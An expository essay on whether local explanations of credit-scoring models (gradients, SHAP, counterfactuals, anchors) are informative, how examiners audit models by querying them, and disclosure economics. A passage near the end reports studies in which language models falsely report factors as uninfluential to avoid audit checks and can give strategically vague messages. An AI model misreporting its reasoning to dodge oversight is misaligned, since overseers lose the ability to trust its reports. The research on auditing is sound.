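To measure the complexity of a set of models, we draw $n$ cases at random, label each one +1 or −1 by coin flip (the $\sigma_i$), and find the model in the set that fits those labels best. The complexity is the average of this best fit over many repetitions. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with only one model has a complexity of 0, because a fixed model on average does no better than chance at matching coin flips.

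We can calculate this for the toy bank with two flags. Of its last 100 applicants, 15 had both flags, 5 had only a low income, 25 had only a listed postcode, and 55 had neither. We count an approval as +1 and a refusal as −1, and assume the recipient knows only that the decision depends on the two flags. With $n$ = 1, we draw one applicant and flip one coin. After our applicant's refusal, the recipient knows the decision for the 15 people with both flags. For each of the other 85, some rule consistent with that refusal matches the coin whichever way it lands.

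Before any explanation: 0.85

After "a higher income would have reversed the refusal": 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60

After "a different address would have reversed the refusal": 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80

Both counterfactuals are informative, but the one about income settles the decision for the 25 people with only a listed postcode, while the one about the address settles it for only 5. The income counterfactual therefore reveals more by this measure, even though it hides the role of the address from our applicant. The definition doesn't account for what the recipient wanted to know, and its developers regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

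A single counterfactual reveals so much here because many applicants look identical to the bank. If the model uses exact incomes, ages and debts, hardly any two applicants match, and a fact about one combination of these values may reveal nothing about anyone else.

### Why a slope at one point can be uninformative

A gradient explanation lists how fast the model's output changes as each input changes, starting from the applicant's own values. LIME approximates this gradient. With only one input, the gradient is the slope of a curve.

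Suppose another bank scores applicants from 0 to 100 based only on income, and approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant who earns €30,000 scores 44, and the bank truthfully reports that the score rises by 2 points per €1,000 at that income. Beyond this, the recipient knows only that the score curve is differentiable, meaning it has a slope everywhere.

Suppose we draw 100 other incomes at random and flip a coin for each to decide whether its score should be near 0 or near 100. Some differentiable curve fits all 100 labels and passes through the applicant's score at €30,000. Its slope there probably differs from the one the bank reports. If the nearest of the other incomes is €30,010, we can bend the curve within €5 of the applicant's income to give it the reported slope without changing the applicant's score. The curve still fits all 100 labels because it hasn't changed at any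 of those incomes.

The same repair works for any incomes and any coin flips, so the curves that remain possible after the report can fit random labels just as well as before. The explanation is therefore uninformative. It rules out every curve with a different slope at €30,000, but for each of those, a nearly identical curve remains possible.

Knowing a little more about the curve may not help. Günther and colleagues prove the same result for polynomials of unlimited degree and for functions that always stay within a small distance of a straight line. Such a function can have tiny steep wiggles, so its slope at one point may be unrelated to the overall trend. Limiting the steepness is not enough either, because the slope could still change abruptly next to the applicant.

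### Attributions, counterfactuals and anchors

SHAP uses the model's outputs for many other people, but it is still uninformative if the model may be a decision tree of any depth. An applicant's marginal SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep tree can divide people into groups so small that it fits any random labels without changing that average or those outputs.

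This remains true even for models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. SHAP recovers the contributions of such a model exactly, apart from a constant. But if each contribution can jump as often as a deep tree's output does, knowing what income contributes at €30,000 doesn't reveal what it contributes at €30,001.

How much a counterfactual reveals about the model depends on whether the method guarantees that it is the closest case to the applicant with the opposite decision. If it is, everyone closer to the applicant than that case must get the same decision as the applicant, which is informative even about very complicated models. Practical tools usually look for a nearby case without guaranteeing that it is the closest, so their output reveals the model's decision only at that single point.

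Günther and colleagues also studied anchors. An anchor is a rule that covers the applicant, and its precision is the share of covered cases that get the same decision. For example, "the bank refuses 99% of applicants who have no savings and earn less than €20,000".

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with limited slope and curvature |
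| Marginal SHAP | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, perhaps not the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth, or a function with limited slope |
| Counterfactual, guaranteed closest | (no such result) | A tree of any depth, or a continuous function |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
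| Anchor with 100% precision | (no such result) | A tree of any depth |

Limited depth helps because a shallow tree has few groups. A tree three questions deep has at most eight. One must give the applicant's decision and another the counterfactual's, which leaves at most six to fit random labels.

A limit on how fast the score can change (a Lipschitz condition) lets a counterfactual settle the decision for a range of people, provided the bank also reports the counterfactual's score. If an income of €35,000 would score 54, and the score never changes by more than 4 points per €1,000, then everyone within €1,000 of that income must score at least 50 and get the same decision.

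The negative results hold however many explanations are collected. Günther and colleagues point out that if each explanation is uninformative, any number of them together is uninformative too.

### How a curvature bound makes a slope useful

The applicant who scored 44 would like to know whether a raise would get the loan approved. The reported slope of 2 points per €1,000 suggests that an extra €3,000 is just enough, but this assumes the curve is straight. A curvature bound limits how far it can depart from a straight line. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ for every extra €1,000, then after a raise of $h$ thousand euros the score must satisfy

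$$\left|f(x_0+h)-f(x_0)-f'(x_0)\,h\right|\le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta h^2$$

For this applicant, the score lies within $\beta h^2/2$ of $44+2h$.

| Curvature bound β | Score after a €4,000 raise | Score after a €10,000 raise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a straight line) | 52 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 51.2 to 52.8 | 59 to 69 |
| 1 | 44 to 60 | 14 to 100 |
| None | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |

With a bound of 0.1, the applicant can be certain that any raise between about €3,300 and €36,700 would be enough. With a bound of 1, no raise is certain to be enough. The lowest possible score peaks at 46, after a raise of €2,000, and falls with larger raises.

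By the formal definition, the slope is informative in both cases. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition gives only a yes or no, and that they do not know how small $\beta$ must be for an explanation to be useful in practice. They also note that "simple" models in this sense can be quite capable, since other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature.

### Explanations certified for a neighbourhood

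A provider can give an informative explanation of a complex model by certifying how the explanation behaves near the applicant. The bank could report the slope of 2 and add that, within €5,000 of the applicant's income, the slope changes by at most 0.1 for every €1,000. The formula then applies within that range, and the applicant knows that a raise of €4,000 would be enough, even though the model may behave erratically for people on much higher incomes. Günther and colleagues prove that such a certificate makes a gradient informative for any differentiable function whose slope has an overall limit.

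Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) built on this in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* to propose what recipients should get. In one example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She is assuming that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good, but a correct counterfactual doesn't guarantee either.

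An explanation card would state how far the advice extends. The researchers' example, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, has the advice that an applicant without savings should save 100 marks. Any larger amount also works, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of dependants might. The researchers prove that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with a region in which it stays valid, or with a region of similar applicants for whom the same change works. Without either, it is uninformative. A counterfactual with a tiny region still counts as informative, but the card shows the applicant that it is nearly useless.

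Cards for SHAP are harder to write, because SHAP values can be stable and still mislead. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor looks at the SHAP values for age of a heart patient and the 50 most similar patients. The values rise with age, which suggests that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But the predicted risk falls, because the SHAP values of other features change with age too. The proposed card also plots how much the prediction can change when only age changes. If that range is wide, the doctor should not use the SHAP plot to predict the effect of age.

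Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards prevent misreadings. The provider also has to calculate the regions, so a recipient must either trust the provider or check the regions by querying the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) derives bounds on how many queries such checks take.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

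Recipients often have a specific question, such as whether increasing a feature would increase the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attribution can answer it. They treated the recipient as running a test with two success rates: how often she correctly detects an increase, and how often she correctly detects that there is none. Each rate is taken on the model where it is lowest. The two rates add up to 100% if she ignores the explanation and either flips a coin (50% on both) or always answers "increase" (100% and 0%).

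By the theorem, no test can beat that total if it is based on attributions that meet two conditions. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution must be the one its own function would get. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks.

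The bank that uses only income shows why. With a single feature, SHAP's attribution is the applicant's score minus the average score in the reference data. This applicant scores 44, so income gets +14 if the average is 30, 0 if it is 44, and −16 if it is 60. Changing how the model scores people far from €30,000 can produce any of these averages, while a raise for this applicant still adds 2 points per €1,000. The score could also fall as income rises around €30,000, with the same three attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any attribution is compatible with any behaviour in a neighbourhood of the applicant, as long as the feature is continuous, some of the reference data lie outside that neighbourhood, and the class of models is flexible enough. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models do not.

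A limit on slope was enough to make a counterfactual informative, but it isn't enough for SHAP to answer the question here. A gradient does answer it for small enough changes. This is compatible with the earlier result about gradients, because a slope can be exactly right at the applicant's income and reveal nothing about the score at an income €4,000 higher.

### Worst cases and real models

One objection is that these theorems allow for models nobody would train. A lender's model is unlikely to have a €10-wide bend exactly at one applicant's income.

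Bilodeau and colleagues partly answered this by studying models that are not worst cases. For a family of simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, they proved that a SHAP value has the wrong sign for the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did on images.

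The objection is therefore stronger for some methods than for others. The researchers suspect that gradients worked on tabular data because the models trained on it were quite simple, and credit scoring also uses tabular data. SHAP failed on ordinary models as well as contrived ones. But the test was about small changes to one person's data, while SHAP compares that person with a reference group. An applicant who wants to know why she scored below the average could still learn something from SHAP.

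The definition of "informative" is also stricter than the ordinary meaning of the word. With the 99%-precision anchor, a recipient can be 99% confident that the bank refused a randomly chosen applicant covered by the rule, so she has learned something. But the anchor is uninformative under the definition if the model may be a tree of any depth. Rademacher complexity is calculated by choosing the best-fitting model after the coin flips, and some deep tree can always place the drawn applicants among the 1% of exceptions. "Uninformative" here means that the explanation guarantees nothing to a recipient who considers every model in the class equally. A recipient who thinks smooth models are more common than jagged ones can still learn from a slope.

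In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026) instead value an explanation by how much it improves performance, on average, on a specified decision task. One of their measures is the best result anyone could achieve with the explanation. An explanation could do well by this standard without guaranteeing anything in the worst case.

Günther and colleagues allow for prior knowledge through the choice of $\mathcal{F}$. A recipient who knows that the bank uses a shallow tree starts with a small class, and the positive results apply to her. But simplicity does not remove every problem. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) found that LIME and Shapley values can fail to detect locally important features reliably, even when calculated exactly and with independent features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail for very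 simple functions when a group of features is correlated, and that attributions to whole groups can succeed.

The recipient also needs to know that the model is simple, which a plain explanation does not show. The paper on explanation cards gives an example that uses a random forest. One person received a correct counterfactual that involved working more hours, but working even longer than that would have reversed the decision again. Someone who saw only the counterfactual could not tell this model from one in which longer hours always help.

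## Checking explanations by querying the model

An examiner who can run the bank's model to check a counterfactual about income can just as easily change the address on the application and find out what the explanation left out. Bordt and colleagues therefore argue that an examiner can't check an explanation without querying the model, but that if she can query it, she would do better to ignore the explanation and test the model herself.

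### The redundancy argument

Bordt and colleagues use "query access" to mean that the examiner can submit any applicant, real or invented, and receive the decision and the explanation. She knows which features the model takes in, but does not see the code or the training data. She could check whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour in similar cases. She could also run the model on her own set of applicants and compare approval rates between groups. If she is looking for discrimination, she can find it with the comparison, whereas the check would only show whether the bank described one decision accurately. Some of her tests may closely resemble explanation methods, since counterfactual explanations also involve changing features. But she designs the tests herself instead of leaving this to the bank, which is what matters to Bordt and colleagues.

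Bordt and colleagues reach the same conclusion for an examiner who also has the code and the training data. She could rule out tampering with the method by confirming that the bank ran a standard one with sensible settings. But she would still have no correct explanation to compare the bank's with, because a complicated model has many defensible ones. She could retrain the model and run more powerful tests, but these would again be her own tests of the model. Bordt and colleagues don't claim that such tests can settle every legal question, and leave open how much an examiner can learn from queries alone.

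The argument assumes that checking an explanation requires query access to the model, and that an explanation adds nothing once the examiner has that access. An explanation could still be useful if recipients could check it without querying the model, or if it reduced the work needed for the examiner's own tests.

### What recipients can check without queries

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a company that explains its decisions online to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. A single guest cannot refute him, because she is wearing those shoes and he did refuse her. Similarly, a model that ignores the sensitive features could have made the same decision about any one person, so a single explanation cannot show whether the real model uses them.

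People can learn more by comparing the model's decisions about them than any of them could alone. If two people match in every legitimate feature and the model accepts only one, it must have used a sensitive feature. This proof uses only the decisions, which supports Bordt and colleagues' view that the explanations are dispensable.

Such pairs can be rare, however. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German loan data and swapped employment, age, foreign-worker status, and sex and marital status between applicants. Swapping all of them at once changed 4.25% of decisions, and swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one changed decision, an examiner needs about 106 random pairs at the first rate and 1,700 at the second. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555 pairs for 99%, but those numbers correspond to 99.9%.) She also has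 to invent the second member of each pair, because a group of real applicants will seldom include two people who match in everything else.

Real applicants could instead compare their decisions with those of others who received the same explanation. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) calls explanations consistent if people who receive the same explanation get the same decision, and sufficient if everyone to whom an explanation applies gets the same decision, even those who received a different explanation. The number of people needed to measure either property grows with the number of distinct explanations. In an experiment with census data, the explanations came from the decision trees that made the decisions, so both scores should have been 1. A few records were enough for a tree with 64 possible explanations, but for one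 with 2,048, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 records.

If every explanation is different, nobody can estimate these scores from a sample. SHAP is always consistent, because its values add up to the output minus a fixed average, so people with the same SHAP values have the same output. But two people rarely have exactly the same SHAP values, so the consistency estimate on the census data was only 0.02. Coarse rounding raised the estimate to as much as 0.95, but the explanation being tested was then vaguer than the one people received.

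### How the number of applicants grows

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied explanations that consist of a region of cases similar to the applicant's and a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. One example is an anchor such as "the bank refuses applicants who have no savings and earn less than €20,000". LIME and gradients also fit this form if we treat them as linear rules for a small neighbourhood. SHAP does not, because it has no obvious region.

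In their framework, users or an auditor pool the decisions and explanations given to randomly drawn applicants, and they cannot choose additional queries. An explanation counts as bad if its rule is wrong for at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the people in its region. The auditor wants to estimate the fraction of explanations that are bad.

The difficulty of checking depends on locality, $\lambda$, the share of the population that falls in the smallest region of any explanation. If the rule about savings covers 5% of applicants, a pool of 1,000 includes about 50 people who can be used to test it. If the rule covers one in a million, the pool probably includes only the person who received the explanation, and the bank could have made the rule up.

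Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove both a lower and an upper bound. If $\epsilon$ is the error that the auditor tolerates in the estimate, these are

$$n_{\text{necessary}} > \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}} \qquad\qquad n_{\text{sufficient}} \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon^2}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants and the upper bound leaves out logarithmic factors. With fewer applicants than the lower bound, any auditing procedure has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate for some model and some set of explanations. When $\epsilon$ is small, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so regions half the size require about twice as many applicants.

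The region an explanation covers can shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. The researchers constructed a population on three nested spheres and a model that gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. They proved that a linear explanation for a person on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or cover at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of features.

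| Features | Largest share that an explanation with fewer errors can cover |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 81 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion |

With 20 features, a pool would need more than a billion applicants before we could expect it to include even one other person in such a region. The proven lower bound is much smaller because its constants are small. For the same locality and a tolerance of 0.01, the proof guarantees a minimum of only 84,000.

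The table illustrates how bad the problem can get, but it is not a forecast for credit scoring, because real applicants' data do not lie on nested spheres and a bank's 20 features overlap. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that people can audit anchors when the data are tabular and have few features. They also stress that passing the audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust. For example, a bank would still pass if it selected a convenient explanation from several true ones.

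Recipients can sometimes check explanations without querying the model, but only if the explanations are broad or often repeated. Even then, a better use of their pooled decisions may be to compare approval rates between groups, which requires no explanations. If 1,000 randomly drawn applicants include 500 from each of two groups, recipients can measure the gap in approval rates to within about six percentage points. They could not tell from the gap alone what caused it, but it is closer to what someone worried about discrimination wants to know.

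### How explanations can save queries

The best reply to the redundancy argument is that explanations might reduce the number of queries an examiner needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies whether they do. Its examiner wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a given feature, meaning that changing this feature alone would change some decisions.

Without explanations, she can test random pairs of applicants who differ only in that feature. If 1% of such pairs get different decisions, she needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. If the bank also explains each decision, the number of queries she needs depends on the kind of model and explanation.

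| Model | Explanation | Worst case | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Closest counterfactual | 1 query | (not tested) |
| Linear | Anchor | About as many as without explanations | Under half as many on census data |
| Decision tree | Path through the tree | In proportion to the size of the tree | 2 to 54 queries on average |

The single query is possible because of the geometry of linear models. Suppose a bank rates income and neighbourhood from 0 to 10 and approves anyone who scores at least 50:

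score = 3 × income + 4 × neighbourhood

An applicant rated 7 for income and 6 for neighbourhood scores 45, which is 5 short. In straight-line distance, the shortest way to the threshold changes each rating in proportion to its weight:

change in a rating = its weight × shortfall / sum of squared weights

Income: 3 × 5 / (9 + 16) = 0.6

Neighbourhood: 4 × 5 / (9 + 16) = 0.8

The closest counterfactual therefore has ratings of 7.6 and 6.8. If the model gave the neighbourhood rating no weight, that rating would have stayed at 6, so one explanation shows whether the model uses it.

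An anchor may reveal much less, because it can be perfectly true and still fall entirely on the applicant's side of the threshold, where it gives no useful information about where the threshold is. Typical anchors did better in the experiments because the examiner could treat many points inside each one as extra answers she didn't have to ask for.

For decision trees, the explanation is the series of questions that led to the decision. In trees trained to predict credit default, the examiner found the sensitive feature after 17 to 54 queries on average, compared with 176 to 905 for random testing. But every tree in the experiments used that feature. To confirm that a tree doesn't use it, she might have to explore the whole tree, which is the worst case in the table. Because this explanation is part of the model itself, the saving is better evidence for using readable models than for post-hoc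 explanations.

The advantage of explanations for linear models also depends on what we compare them with. *XAudit* compares them with random pairs and with methods that learn the whole model. An examiner can do better than either if the model is linear and accepts any ratings. Suppose she has one approved application, with ratings of 10 and 10, and one refused, with 0 and 0. She submits the application halfway between them, keeps the half where the decision changes, and repeats. After ten queries, she has an approved and a refused application whose scores differ by less than 0.07. She then raises the refused application's neighbourhood rating by a point, which raises its score by 4, enough for approval. Lowering the rating would detect a negative weight, so about 12 queries can replace the single explanation.

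All these reductions in the number of queries require the examiner to know what kind of model she is querying. Godinot, Trédan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if the company may manipulate the audit and its model can fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries outperforms random sampling for estimating properties such as equal approval rates.

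### When the explanations may be false

*XAudit* assumes that the bank's decisions and explanations are truthful. Yadav and colleagues also discuss the case where the decisions are correct but the explanations may not be. The examiner then has to check the explanations before she relies on them, which can take more queries than the explanations save.

To check an anchor, an auditor samples people it covers and counts how many get the stated decision. By Yadav and colleagues' formula, she needs up to 18,400 people to measure this share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, while the direct test took 299 pairs. They therefore recommend testing without explanations when the provider may well be lying. An anchor that supposedly has no exceptions takes fewer people to check, because a single exception refutes it. Sampling 299 people would probably reveal an exception rate of 1%,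 but this checks only one explanation.

One query can confirm that a counterfactual changes the decision, but checking that it is the closest one can be much harder. Suppose the bank with the two ratings reports that raising the income rating from 7 to 8.67 would have been enough for approval, and calls this the closest counterfactual. An examiner can confirm with one query that the decision changes, but if she also believes that the counterfactual is the closest, she will wrongly conclude that the neighbourhood has no weight. To expose the error she must find a closer approved application, and Yadav and colleagues note that this search can be computationally hard for some kinds of model. For this bank she could use the 12-query test, but she would then have the answer to her original question and no longer need the counterfactual.

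An examiner might avoid the problem by using explanations only to decide what to test, as a developer does. If the bank reports that income and debts were decisive, she could use most of her limited queries to test those two features and trust only the test results. But the bank then has a reason to leave features it doesn't want tested out of its explanations.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, analysed this incentive for language models that report how much each part of an input affected an answer. The auditor checks a reported figure by replacing that part several times and counting how often the answer changes. The penalty is the squared difference between the report and the count. Suppose two factors each change the answer half of the time, and the auditor can afford to test one of them three times:

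Expected penalty for reporting the true value of 0.5: 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083

Expected penalty for reporting 0, if tested: 0.5² + 0.083 = 0.333

The honest report also receives a penalty, because three trials rarely give exactly one half. Honesty is still the better choice if the auditor picks which factor to test without looking at the report. But if she tests only factors that the model reports as important, a model that reports 0 for both is never tested and receives no penalty.

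In a simulation, an agent that minimised its expected penalty falsely reported 36.9% of factors as having no influence when the tests were chosen based on its report. Reserving 10% of the tests for factors chosen without regard to the report raised truthful reporting to about 98%. The share needed depends on the noise. In the example with two factors, the expected penalty for silence is 0.333 times the reserved share, so honesty leads to a lower penalty only if that share is above 25%. With ten trials instead of three, 9% is enough.

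Real language models mostly followed these incentives when the researchers showed them the expected payoff of each possible report. They adapted much less when they had to work out the best report from a description of the rules. A bank's lawyers would probably work it out, so an examiner who uses the bank's explanations to save queries should still spend some queries on features that the explanations rank low.

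Explanations are thus useful to an examiner with few queries, at least if the model is of a known, simple kind. But the largest savings in queries require her to trust the bank, and in an adversarial setting she is examining the model because she can't. Cryptography could partly replace that trust by proving that the bank computed an explanation as stated. According to *ExpProof* (2025), such a proof would not help if the bank had trained the model itself to make biased decisions while producing harmless-looking explanations.

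### When the model's answers may be false

Bordt and colleagues advise testing the model directly, but the examiner then has to trust that the model she queries is the one that decides about customers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators usually announce an audit in advance, so a company can give the auditor different answers from those it gives its users.

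It may not need to change many. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the minimum number of answers that a company must change to pass a test of equal approval rates:

changed answers = (real gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

If an audit covers 200 people from each of two groups and the gap between the groups is one percentage point too large, changing 2 of the 400 answers is enough to bring it within the limit. An examiner who secretly knew the right answers for 20 of these people would have about a 10% chance of noticing.

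A company can also answer every query truthfully and replace the model afterwards. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) gives a formula for how much unfairness this could introduce if the new model must agree with the old one only on the people the examiner tested. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups and approves half of each, and the examiner tests 400 of them. Whichever 400 she chooses, the formula allows a new model with a gap of 60 percentage points between the groups' approval rates. This assumes the bank can use any rule. In the paper's experiments, ordinary models left less room for manipulation.

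These results weaken the advice to test the model directly, but they do not make explanations more useful. The bank also supplies the explanations, and an examiner who checks them by querying the model still relies on the bank's answers. If every decision and explanation she receives comes from a substitute model, Yadav and colleagues see no way for her to detect the substitution. They suggest that the company give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries.

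Other remedies make false answers riskier. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the auditor collect labelled cases of her own and compare the company's answers with them. She must keep these cases secret, because a company that knows what she expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. Godinot and colleagues propose using cryptography to hide the queries that count among a much larger set that the company must answer, so that it has to falsify many more answers to be sure of passing.

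An advantage of using pooled decisions about real customers is that the bank has already acted on them, so it can't make up a more favorable answer for the examiner without contradicting the letters it sent those customers.

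## Explanations as disclosure by an interested party

A recipient who cannot query the model can still ask why the bank sent this explanation and not another. Economists have studied the general problem for decades, using models in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not and wants to influence the receiver's decision. The receiver knows what the sender wants and discounts the message accordingly, and the sender expects this. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

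Here the bank is the sender, and the applicant or examiner is the receiver. How much the receiver can learn depends on what the bank can do. In cheap talk, the bank can say anything. In verifiable disclosure, it can leave things out but cannot lie. In Bayesian persuasion, it decides how to produce the evidence before it knows the result, and must then report that result.

### Cheap talk

An explanation is cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the recipient cannot check it. The customer in the Austrian case was roughly in this position when the credit agency told her about its "equal weighting". Cheap talk can still be informative if the two sides' interests partly coincide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that the sender then reveals, in effect, only which of several intervals contains the truth.

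Suppose a bank's model deserves a fairness rating between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the bank knows the deserved rating. The examiner wants to give the model that rating. The bank wants one 0.12 higher, but no higher than that, because a much higher rating would bring complaints later. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the rating given and the one it wants.

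The bank cannot credibly report an exact figure because it wants a rating 0.12 above the true one. If the examiner believed exact reports, a bank whose model is at 0.50 would report 0.62. If she subtracted 0.12 from every report, the bank would report 0.74, and each further correction would lead it to inflate the figure again. The bank can credibly report "low" for models below 0.26 and "high" for the rest. The examiner then assigns the middle of the reported range, 0.13 or 0.63. A bank with a model at 0.20 wants a rating of 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, so it reports "low". A bank with a model at 0.30 wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so it reports "high".

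At the dividing line $t$, the rating that the bank wants is exactly halfway between the two on offer. If $b$ is the bank's bias, then

$$t+b=\tfrac12\left(\frac{t}{2}+\frac{1+t}{2}\right)\quad\text{so}\quad t=\tfrac12-2b$$

A bias of 0.12 gives 0.26. At a bias of 0.25 the dividing line reaches 0, the "low" message disappears, and the examiner learns nothing. Smaller biases allow more messages. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the largest possible number as

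$$N(b)=\left\lceil -\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{1+\tfrac{2}{b}}\,\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The last column of the table compares the examiner's average squared error with what it would be if the bank sent nothing.

| Bank's bias | Messages that survive | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 16% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 32% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 42% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% |

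Even two messages remove more than half of the error. But each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, so the most favourable message is the vaguest. "Low" places the model within a range of 0.26, and "high" only within one of 0.74.

The bank may not communicate even this much to the examiner. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores everything the sender says, since a sender whom nobody believes has no reason to choose its words carefully. If the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, no equilibrium is better for either of them than this one, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Talk is equally useless if the bank wants approval whatever the truth and the examiner can only approve or refuse, because every bank would send whichever message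 led to approval most often.

Cheap talk from a bank can help an applicant who wants advice on reapplying, but not one who suspects discrimination, because the bank would deny it whether or not it had occurred.

Real senders are sometimes more forthcoming than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in this game. At a bias of 0.12, the messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. The models mostly reported the true value plus their own bias, which a receiver who knows the bias can subtract. People in earlier laboratory experiments also often revealed more than predicted. But when the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, those trained to reason step by step named a correct interval in 20 to 99% of their messages. These models were therefore capable of strategic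 vagueness, and a bank that has taken legal advice probably is too.

### Verifiable disclosure

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, where the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. An explanation counts as verifiable disclosure if the recipient can confirm it, for instance by recalculating an attribution from the model and the reference data. Explanations that might be checked, with a penalty if they turn out to be false, fall in between, as in the audits that Zhang and colleagues analysed.

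Being allowed to stay silent may not help the sender much. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers expect that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product. Grossman made a similar argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). Economists call the result unravelling because it happens in steps. Senders with the most favourable information disclose it, so buyers think less of those who stay silent, which gives senders with the next most favourable information a reason to disclose too, and so on.

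Suppose models come in four grades, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and each grade is equally common. A bank can either prove its model's grade at no cost or say nothing, and the examiner rates each silent bank at the average grade of all silent banks.

| Grades that stay silent | Rating for silence | Grades that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5 | 3 and 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
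| 1 | 1 | None |

If every bank stays silent, those with grades 3 and 4 are rated lower than they deserve, so they disclose. This lowers the rating for silence to 1.5, so the grade 2 banks disclose too. Only the worst banks are still silent, and their silence reveals their grade, so the examiner knows every bank's grade even though no law requires disclosure.

The same reasoning applies to details that a bank leaves out of an explanation. A bank whose score ignored postcodes would get a SHAP value of zero for the postcode when comparing an applicant with all past applicants, and would lose nothing by stating that comparison group. If the bank reported a zero without stating the comparison group, an applicant who reasoned like the examiner would therefore take this as a sign that the bank uses postcodes and had compared her only with her neighbours.

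### When silence means little

Unravelling stops early if the recipient does not know what the provider could have shown. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not harm the firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, a manager may have no information, and investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has none or is withholding it.

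Suppose half of the banks, of all grades, have no proof of their grade because they never tested their models. They have to stay silent, and their average grade is 2.5. If the grade 1 and grade 2 banks that do have proof also stay silent, two-thirds of the silent banks are untested, and the rating for silence is

(2/3 × 2.5) + (1/3 × 1.5) = 2.17

In this example, a grade 2 bank now does better by hiding its proof whenever more than a third of banks have none to show. The examiner then overrates the banks that hide their proof and underrates good banks that never ran the test.

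This also gives a bank a reason not to test its model. A bank that has never calculated whether a different address would have changed a decision can truthfully tell the applicant that it has no such result. Records of which tests a bank has run would make that excuse harder to use. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that, in the stock market, firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has information.

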